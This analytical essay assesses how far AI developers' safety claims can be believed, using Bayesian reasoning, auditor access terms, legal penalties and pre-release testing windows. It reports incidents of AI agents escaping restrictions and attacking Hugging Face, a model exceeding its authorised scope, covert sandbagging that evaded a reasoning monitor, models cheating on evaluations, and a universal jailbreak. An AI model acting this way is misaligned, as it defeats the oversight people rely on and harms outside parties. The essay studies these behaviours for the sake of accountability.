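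The 2023 report compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a detailed system card for GPT-4, but the report argued that the earlier launch of ChatGPT, which set off a rush among competitors, had overshadowed that signal. Anthropic had held back its first Claude model until others released something similar, and the report treated the lost revenue as an instalment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. It added that hardly anyone noticed, because Anthropic explained the delay in the middle of a long document.

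Anthropic's delay only partly meets Spence's test. A careless company with a model ready in 2022 would probably have sold it, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But a young company might also have waited because it lacked the staff or computing power to serve customers, and the main evidence for Anthropic's motive was its own essay.

Toner was a director of OpenAI when the report came out in October 2023. According to the *New York Times*, Altman complained to her that it criticised OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's, and told colleagues that it was dangerous for OpenAI during a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the company. Toner defended it as an academic paper. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. The board dismissed him in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid. He returned within days, and she left.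 A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in 2024 that it was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by concerns about product safety.

An OpenAI director had little to gain by ranking a competitor above the company, so the comparison deserves more weight than if an Anthropic director had made it. The quarrel is also a reason to infer little from other insiders' silence, since they can suffer for criticizing the company.

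### Pauses, a shelved model and a late one

In 2026 several developers gave up time or products and said safety was the reason. The table grades these acts by how much the developer gave up, whether a careless rival could have copied them, and whether outsiders could confirm them.

| Act | Cost | Could a careless rival copy it? | Could outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August | Two weeks of some training; its largest planned run waited until August 28 | Yes, especially after a public incident | No |
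| OpenAI's wider pause, September | Most use of tools by its most capable models, for an open-ended period | Yes, but it would hurt | No |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Yes, if the model was disappointing anyway | The missing release, but not the reason |
| Anthropic's pauses, August | Several weeks of riskier training and of external cybersecurity tests | Yes | No |
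| Anthropic's postponed training, November | About two months | Yes, if it was short of computing power anyway | Perhaps its embedded assessors |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model | Unknown | Yes, because models are often late | No |

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents had escaped their restrictions, so a reader has to weigh the incidents as well as the pauses. Suppose the reader thinks a developer is as likely to be careful as careless, and that 20% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones would have such an incident. Learning of one lowers the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 25%. If 80% of careful developers would then pause, and 40% of careless ones would do so under pressure from the press and the victim, the pause raises the probability to 40%, so the reader should still trust the developer less than before the incident.

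The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most informative of OpenAI's three acts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A result on OpenAI's release tests can therefore stop a release. Outsiders had little reason to assume this, because nobody had published the tests' failing score. This makes a pass by a later model more informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the system cards for GPT-6.2 cover whether agents get around explicit refusals or exceed their permissions, so readers can see results on the kind of fault that reportedly held back its predecessor.

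But OpenAI gave up less than it first seemed. GPT-6.2 Astra was already out when Mowshowitz wrote *AI #197* in early December, so OpenAI had lost perhaps two months of sales of a better model, and it kept selling its existing one during that time. It could also have had commercial reasons to skip a version.

Anthropic's November postponement is harder to interpret. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and an unforced delay is a better sign than a forced one. But Anthropic announced it in the same month as its share sale, when looking careful might have been worth more than two months of training. Its August halt to external cybersecurity tests also meant that those tests produced no new evidence about the models during the halt.

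Meta's delay is the weakest of these signals. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited it in September while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. Outsiders could not tell whether the model was unsafe or just unfinished, and Zuckerberg was using the delay to support his argument. A likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of Meta being careful seems generous enough, compared with perhaps 2 for OpenAI's shelved release. Both figures are judgements, and the one for OpenAI leaves out the incidents that came before the release was shelved.

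### Letting assessors in

Opening records to outsiders comes closest to meeting Spence's condition, because a company with something to hide risks more by doing it. How much more depends on the terms of access. If the company decides which records the assessors read, whom they question and what they publish, a careless company risks little more than a careful one by letting them in.

Until recently, companies kept close control over outside evaluations. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei promised outside assessors deep access to Anthropic, and on September 12 Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with access like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies then sought significant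 control over what assessors could publish.

Anthropic reached terms with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16.

| Assessor | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto over findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
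| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models used only internally |
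| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies restricting publication on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors. Miles Brundage had noted earlier, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, that the information that would prove a company harmless may itself compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. One remedy he suggested was neutral auditors who could attest that a claim is true without sharing all the evidence. He pointed out that inspectors already check chemical factories for weapons production while protecting trade secrets.

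That remedy only works if the auditor can reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it. Anthropic's terms with METR allow this, but they are not typical of its partnerships. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. According to METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement described. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

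OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and OpenAI had to approve the people Transluce sent. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He thought Goodfire's work looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

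Interviews are a particular weakness. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If other employees approach Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer worried about a safeguard could therefore not discuss it with Apollo without involving OpenAI, and at Boeing and General Motors, engineers like this knew the important facts.

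OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not yet approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. Some of the critics have interests at stake. The three former safety researchers who accused OpenAI of retreating from the pledge had recently lost their jobs there, and the parent company of Mother Jones, which doubted that the assessments were independent, is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the terms are public, so readers can compare them with the pledge without relying on OpenAI or its critics.

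Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026) argued that meaningful testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later Apollo accepted much less and called the arrangement a pilot. In early December Alex Meinke, its head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, that it was only a starting point, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Apollo risks losing future access by complaining, which is a reason to take the complaint seriously, but public pressure also helps it negotiate.

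Another objection is that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made it in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adding that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Small teams can still catch problems that leave many traces. If assessors read a random 5% of a company's records and a problem appears in 20 of them, they have a 64% chance of seeing it. If it appears in only one record, the chance is 5%. If the company picks the 5%, the chance may be zero, however many assessors there are.

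An assessor's endorsement should count for more when the assessor had wider access. The reader in the pathogen example was 88% confident in the claim after hearing it from the developer. Suppose assessors would endorse a true claim 95% of the time. With wide access, they might catch 70% of false claims and endorse the other 30%. They would then be 3.2 times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, and their endorsement would raise the reader's confidence to 96%. With narrow access, they might catch only 20% of false claims, and their endorsement would raise it to just 90%. Both results assume that the assessors would not miss the capability for the same reasons as the developer's staff.

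An assessor that cannot reach a conclusion may still supply evidence. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told it. If a developer would refuse requests to check 30% of its true claims, to protect trade secrets, and 60% of its false ones, a refusal would cut the reader's confidence in a claim from 88% to 79%.

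### Statements against the speaker's interest

American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception when the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A calculation shows why such statements deserve more weight. Suppose developers would admit that a model can help make a pathogen 40% of the time when it can, and 4% of the time when it cannot, out of caution or error. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 10. A reader who gave the capability a 20% chance would raise that to 71% after the admission, whereas the usual reassurance lowered the same reader's estimate by only eight points.

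Even when an admission deserves little credit for candour, like OpenAI's about Hugging Face, its content is just as believable. But it is evidence only for what it admits. Advertisers sometimes concede a small fault to make the rest of the advertisement more persuasive, and a system card that lists several minor failures at length could have the same effect. The reader should believe the minor failures and discount everything else as usual.

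### When a warning is also an advertisement

Sceptics object that AI developers' warnings are not against their interest. A developer that describes its product as dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and some customers and investors will pay for power. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because of possible misuse, and critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic's safety warning that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research appeared in a share-sale filing, where readers could take it as a forecast of growth.

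A developer's statement is more credible when it gives customers no reason to pay more for the product. OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical in cybersecurity might attract security firms and governments, although it also led OpenAI to limit access to the model's full abilities. No customer would pay more because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and OpenAI was slow to notice. Admissions about control and monitoring therefore deserve something like the ratio of 10 above. Warnings that also advertise a capability deserve a lower ratio. Developers might issue them 50% of the time when the capability is present and 20% of the time when it is absent. That ratio of 2.5 would raise a reader's probability that the capability is present from 20% to 38%.

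Another version of the objection is that developers want rules that hurt smaller rivals. Altman suggested to a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government license powerful models, and critics accused him of trying to keep competitors out. The economist Bruce Yandle had described 40 years earlier how people with moral and commercial motives can support the same rule. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws increased their sales. A rule that benefits a company can still be a good one, and the company's warning can still be true.

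The rules a developer supports or opposes give some indication of its motives. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have mainly burdened the largest developers. OpenAI opposed it and said it preferred federal rules. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. The bill would have been of little use to a developer that wanted to burden small rivals. If a developer warns of catastrophe but opposes rules that would bind it, readers have a reason to discount the warning. Amodei's second essay on pacing AI development, which Mowshowitz summarised in December, sets out what legislation should contain and lists steps Anthropic has already taken alone. Those steps are hard to explain as an attack on rivals, because they burden only Anthropic.

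Individuals sometimes give up more to speak than companies do. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. Someone who only wanted attention would probably have signed, so his refusal is strong evidence that he believed his warnings about the company. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, since people can be sincerely mistaken about danger as well as safety.

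## What a developer would lose if its claim proved false

A company that shelves a model pays for it whether or not its safety claims are true. Most safety claims cost nothing to publish, so apart from conscience, what keeps a developer honest is the prospect that someone will expose a false one. For a developer that cares only about money, honesty pays if

*chance of exposure × loss if exposed > gain from the false claim*

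If a false sentence in a system card would earn a developer $100 million and exposure would cost it $500 million, the developer has a financial reason to tell the truth when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%.

The gain from a false claim is the extra money the developer makes by not telling the truth. If the truth would have meant another week of work on safeguards, the gain is a week of extra sales. If the truth would have kept the model off the market, the gain is the whole profit from the model. The loss includes fines, damages, cancelled contracts and staff who leave because they no longer trust their employer. The loss usually comes later than the gain, so an impatient company gives it less weight.

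A lie is less likely to be exposed when outsiders cannot check the claim, because proving the lie takes several steps. Suppose a developer's staff discover that a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, but publish the usual statement that it cannot. Outsiders might have a 50% chance of discovering the capability after release. They would then need evidence that the staff had known, since the developer could say that its tests had missed it. If they had a 20% chance of getting that evidence, the chance of exposing the lie would be 10%. The chance would be lower still for a model that only the developer's staff use.

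Developers are sometimes exposed. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. But the deterrent depends on how likely a developer thinks exposure is, and a company can badly underestimate that, as Volkswagen did.

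### Reputation over many releases

A developer that expects to release many models has more to lose than the profit from one. Suppose that being believed is worth $200 million per release, and that the company values each release 80% as much as the one before it, because money now is worth more than money later and the company may not survive. Its reputation is then worth $800 million over all future releases. If a lie about the current model would gain $150 million but has a 25% chance of being exposed and destroying that reputation, the expected loss is $200 million, which is more than the gain.

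Fear of losing credibility keeps a speaker honest only while the future matters enough. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) shows how a speaker can build trust in order to exploit it. In his model, a listener deals repeatedly with a speaker who may be a friend, with the same interests as the listener, or an enemy, with opposite ones. An enemy may tell the truth about unimportant matters so that the listener believes him when the stakes are high. He then lies, and loses his credibility once the listener finds out.

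A developer's interests are not simply opposed to the public's, but its record of honesty about minor models can still mislead, because accurate reports are good evidence of honesty only where a dishonest developer would have been tempted to lie. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a developer is honest, and the developer then publishes five accurate system cards for minor models. If a dishonest developer would also have reported those models accurately, to protect its credibility for a flagship, the reader should stay at 80%. If a dishonest developer would have lied in 30% of such cards, and readers would always have caught it, the five accurate cards should raise the figure to 96%.

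A dishonest speaker also loses less credibility when a false claim could have been an honest mistake. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, extends Sobel's model to financial insiders. If an insider's information is sometimes wrong, investors cannot tell whether a false forecast was a lie or a mistake, so it damages his credibility without destroying it, and he can mislead them again. Safety tests are imperfect enough that developers could also pass off a lie as a mistake.

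### Races and share sales

A race between developers raises the gain from a false claim, since customers who adopt the first good model may never switch to the second. It can also make a reputation worth less. If the company in the example thinks a rival may soon make its products worthless, it might value each release only half as much as the one before. Its future reputation is then worth $200 million instead of $800 million, and the expected loss from the lie falls to $50 million, which makes a previously unprofitable lie profitable. But a race can also make a reputation worth more to a company that expects to win and dominate the market for decades.

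When a developer sells shares, buyers pay up front for the profits they expect over many years, so a reassuring safety claim can raise the price. If the claim later proves false, part of the loss falls on the new shareholders. Existing owners therefore gain if the bad news arrives after they have sold. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the states demanded records from OpenAI about a week after it had confidentially filed for a share sale that could value it at nearly $1 trillion.

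Two things weaken this incentive. Insiders usually have to wait some months after a share sale before they can sell their own shares. American investors can also sue over a materially false statement in the sale documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A safety claim in those documents therefore deserves more weight than the same claim in a launch post. Anthropic stated in an update to its filing that it had met its threshold for AI research, and its lawyers may be a large part of the reason the statement appeared there.

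### How hard do investors punish false reports?

Financial fraud gives a sense of how large reputational losses can be. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. They measured how far each company's shares fell as the news came out, subtracted the amounts due to correcting the inflated accounts and to legal penalties, and treated the rest as lost reputation.

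Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times as large. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and about three more. Legal penalties made up 36 cents of the additional loss. The method may overstate lost reputation because it includes losses from any other bad news that investors inferred from the scandal. The study covers only companies that regulators caught.

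Environmental violations produced a very different result. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined 478 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by about as much as the fines, damages and clean-up costs would explain, so almost none of the fall reflected lost reputation.

This is probably because of who was harmed. A company that deceives its investors or suppliers has to deal with them again, and they will demand better terms or go elsewhere. People who live downstream from a factory usually have no business with it to withdraw.

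A false claim about pathogens is closer to the environmental case, because the people at risk are mostly not the developer's customers. A bank's staff can use a model safely every day even if a stranger could use it to make a weapon. A false claim that a filter protects customers' data is closer to the financial case, since the bank itself would suffer and could switch to a competitor. Claims about containment fall between the two. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, but a business that lets the same agents into its own systems also has reason to worry.

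The comparison with pollution is too pessimistic for two reasons. Many people who work on frontier models care about safety, and a developer that lied about it could lose staff who are hard to replace. Once a developer has sold shares to the public, a false safety claim may also deceive its investors, who punish deception. But no company can lose more than it owns, and the worst outcomes, such as a pandemic, could do far more damage than any developer could pay for.

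### What the law could cost a developer at the end of 2026

If reputation does little to protect people who are not customers, their protection has to come mainly from legal penalties. The largest are European. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for, among other things, supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" when the Commission requests information. Carelessness is enough, so the Commission need not prove that the provider lied. It has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

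That ground covers answers to the Commission, so a misleading launch post would have to break some other duty in the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first binding requests on August 29, some of them about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

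California's law addresses safety claims more directly. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one where the model helps with a biological weapon. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

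The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects a developer whose careful tests missed something. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption.

The law probably does more to raise the chance that a false claim is exposed than to increase what the developer would lose. A developer that redacts a required document has to explain the redaction, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law also bars developers from punishing employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Both provisions make it easier to establish later what the staff knew.

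New York's RAISE Act contains a similar ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators have already cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

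An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, but under its general powers it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Once a company is under an FTC order, a second offence would be much more expensive.

### The states' lawsuits

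State attorneys general have also turned to older consumer protection laws not written for AI. On October 14, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. They allege that ChatGPT has harmed young and vulnerable users and that the company misled people about whether its safety testing was adequate. The states want civil penalties, damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established the allegations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said no system is perfect, and that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them.

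Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and its complaint includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Personal liability matters to the exposure condition because the people who decide what a company says may have left or sold their shares before the company faces the consequences.

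In the case closest to the subject of safety claims, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The suit claims a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office also says OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions about such incidents.

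OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July and said it had cooperated with the attorney general, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The reply does not address whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate. A court will have to decide that, and whether OpenAI's staff knew of the weaknesses when the company gave those assurances.

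A state's complaint, like a developer's safety claim, comes from an interested party. Most state attorneys general are elected, and suing a famous company brings attention whether or not the suit succeeds. The fact that eight states sued therefore deserves little weight, and any internal records that emerge in court deserve more. But the suits already affect developers' incentives, because developers must now consider that a state may treat a safety promise as a sales claim.

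Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he alleges. That remedy would take away the gain from a false claim, but it cannot deter one on its own. If a developer has a 10% chance of losing the $100 million it made from a lie, it still expects to keep $90 million on average.

### A fine against a week's head start

Suppose a developer had a turnover of $20 billion last year and now sells at a rate of $60 billion a year, or about $1.15 billion a week. Its new model would raise sales by 10%. An accurate account of the model's risks would delay the release by a week, so a misleading account that avoided the delay would bring in about $115 million in extra revenue.

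The EU's maximum fine is 3% of the developer's $20 billion revenue last year, or $600 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, as in the pathogen example, the expected fine is $60 million, and the developer would profit from the misleading account. The table shows how this result changes with the size of the penalty.

| Penalty | Expected cost at a 10% chance of exposure | Chance of exposure needed to cancel the gain |
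|---|---|---|
| EU maximum, $600 million | $60 million | 19% |
| A third of the EU maximum, $200 million | $20 million | 58% |
| One California penalty at the maximum, $1 million | $0.1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $200 million fine plus lost reputation of 7.5 times as much | $170 million | 7% |

The last row uses the ratio from the study of financial fraud, so it fits claims that deceive customers or investors. California's penalty adds little to the loss, as the row above shows, although the state could allege several violations at once.

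The example uses revenue, but serving the extra customers costs money. If half of the $115 million were profit, the gain would be about $58 million, and the maximum European fine would just outweigh it at a 10% chance of exposure. But telling the truth might delay the model by far more than a week. A ten-week delay would cost $1.15 billion in revenue, which is more than the maximum fine even if exposure were certain. Rapid growth makes the fine a weaker deterrent, because the law bases it on last year's turnover while the gain comes from this year's.

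This calculation is more useful for adjusting the likelihood ratio than for predicting what a company will publish, because companies also weigh other things and many of their staff would refuse to lie whatever the gain. The antidepressant trials suggested that a developer might misreport 31% of the dangerous capabilities it detects. With tests that miss 20% of them, that gave a ratio of about 2.2. If customers would quickly notice a false claim and leave, a reader might lower the misreporting rate to 10%, which would raise the ratio to about 3.5. If the claim concerns an internal model during a close race, the reader might raise the rate to 60%, which would lower the ratio to about 1.4. A reader who was 80% confident beforehand would end at 93% with the higher ratio and 85% with the lower one.

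Even a penalty that stopped every lie would raise the ratio only to about 4.9, because the tests would still miss the capability one time in five. To raise it further, the penalty would have to make developers test more thoroughly. The European rule, which also punishes negligence, and California's requirement that a mistaken statement be reasonable as well as sincere both give developers some reason to do so.

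## Discounting tests done against a release deadline

Many safety claims rest on a null result, meaning that testers looked for a problem and found none. A null result is more reassuring the more likely the testers were to find the problem if it existed. That likelihood depends partly on the testing window, the time they had with the model before its release, which the developer usually sets.

### How quickly a clean search reduces doubt

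Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a certain hazard, and that testers would find it at a steady rate of 5% a day. At that rate they would have an even chance of finding it within two weeks. The chance that they would still have missed it is

*chance of a miss = e^(−0.05 × days)*

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. For a week, this comes to 70%. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have the hazard, and a week of testing would miss it in 70 of them. The other 900 would pass because they are harmless. A model that passes is therefore one of 970, and the chance that it has the hazard is about 7.3%. Sixty days of testing would miss the hazard in only 5 of the 100, which leaves a chance of about 0.6%. A clean week has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 in favour of the model being harmless, even if every tester is honest and competent, while 60 clean days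 have a ratio of 20.

The calculation assumes that testers are as likely to find the hazard on the last day as on the first. But outside testers may spend the first days connecting their tools to the model. If that takes three days of the week, a clean result leaves 8.3%. Later on, testers run out of promising ideas and find less each day.

Single trials are also getting longer as models take on longer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra had to attack a widely used web browser without expert guidance. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack and another 12 to adapt it to the browser's official version. Testers who stopped the run after a day would have recorded no working attack.

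Some hazards may escape the tests however long they run. OpenAI told Astra to fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose, known as sandbagging, and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show that Astra would sandbag without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. If the tests could never find 30% of hazards, 60 days of testing without finding one would leave a 3.6% chance that a hazard was present, and no amount of further testing would bring that below 3.2%.

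### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing times. Eight people familiar with the matter said staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models, and that testing had become less thorough, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, but testers had days for o3. It also reports that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve further training on specialised data, only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

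The contrast between six months and a few days is probably too stark. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release but did not say how long each had access. For o3, OpenAI's system card gave the length of METR's work as 15 days, while METR called it three weeks. Both details come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked. It includes only disclosed testing windows, so it may not be representative. But none of the windows it gives for models since o3 is close to six months.

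The table combines entries from that list with three later cases. METR did not say how long it spent on GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had "a limited amount of testing time" for part of its work on Astra, according to OpenAI's card. AISI had no time with Claude Mythos 5.1 before release because Anthropic declined to let it test the model, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The last column counts every stated day as a full day of search at the 5% rate.

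| Model | Tester | Stated window | Chance of hazard after a clean result (10% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days | 7.3% |
| o3 (2025) | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 5.0% or 3.7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Three weeks | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | AISI | 8 days | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | AISI | 3 working days | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 6.9% |
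| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Not stated | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI | "Limited", no figure | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | AISI | None | 10% |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what testers can do in such windows. In three weeks or less, they can prompt the model, try known kinds of attack and run public benchmarks, which often uncovers only obvious problems. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a model needs for long tasks, or repeat tests that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is longer than any window stated in the table. The paper draws on published reports and discussions with experts, and does not measure how much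 more testers find when they have longer, so the 5% rate remains a guess.

A short testing window sometimes produces no result, which does not count as a pass. Apollo Research received two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in the last days of January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. AISI could not complete its tests of whether people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent.

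### A different version and a lenient reading

Testers often receive a model before the developer has finished it. According to The Decoder, a former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, versions saved while development continues. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer testing periods make the tested version more likely to differ from the released one, because a model may change a lot in 20 business days.

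Safeguards can change even later than the model does. AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different harmful requests, in only six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaw and that its outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. But AISI could not check that version, so its only result concerned safeguards that OpenAI had since changed.

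Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hazard in the released version entered after the tests. The chance that the release contains a hazard would then be 2.6% instead of 0.6% after 60 days of clean tests, and 7.8% instead of 7.3% after a clean week. The possibility of a late change therefore weakens the evidence from a long test much more than from a short one, which provided little evidence to begin with.

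A deadline also gives staff a reason to read a borderline result as a pass, since a fail may mean more safeguards or a later launch. Some results can be read in very different ways. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. METR estimated 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. A developer in a hurry could have published only the lowest and truthfully said that it had followed METR's standard method.

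Developers sometimes choose the less flattering reading of a test result. On one test of practical biology knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. OpenAI then counted all of Astra's refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. But the company was already keeping its High-level biology safeguards in place, so the stricter reading added little burden.

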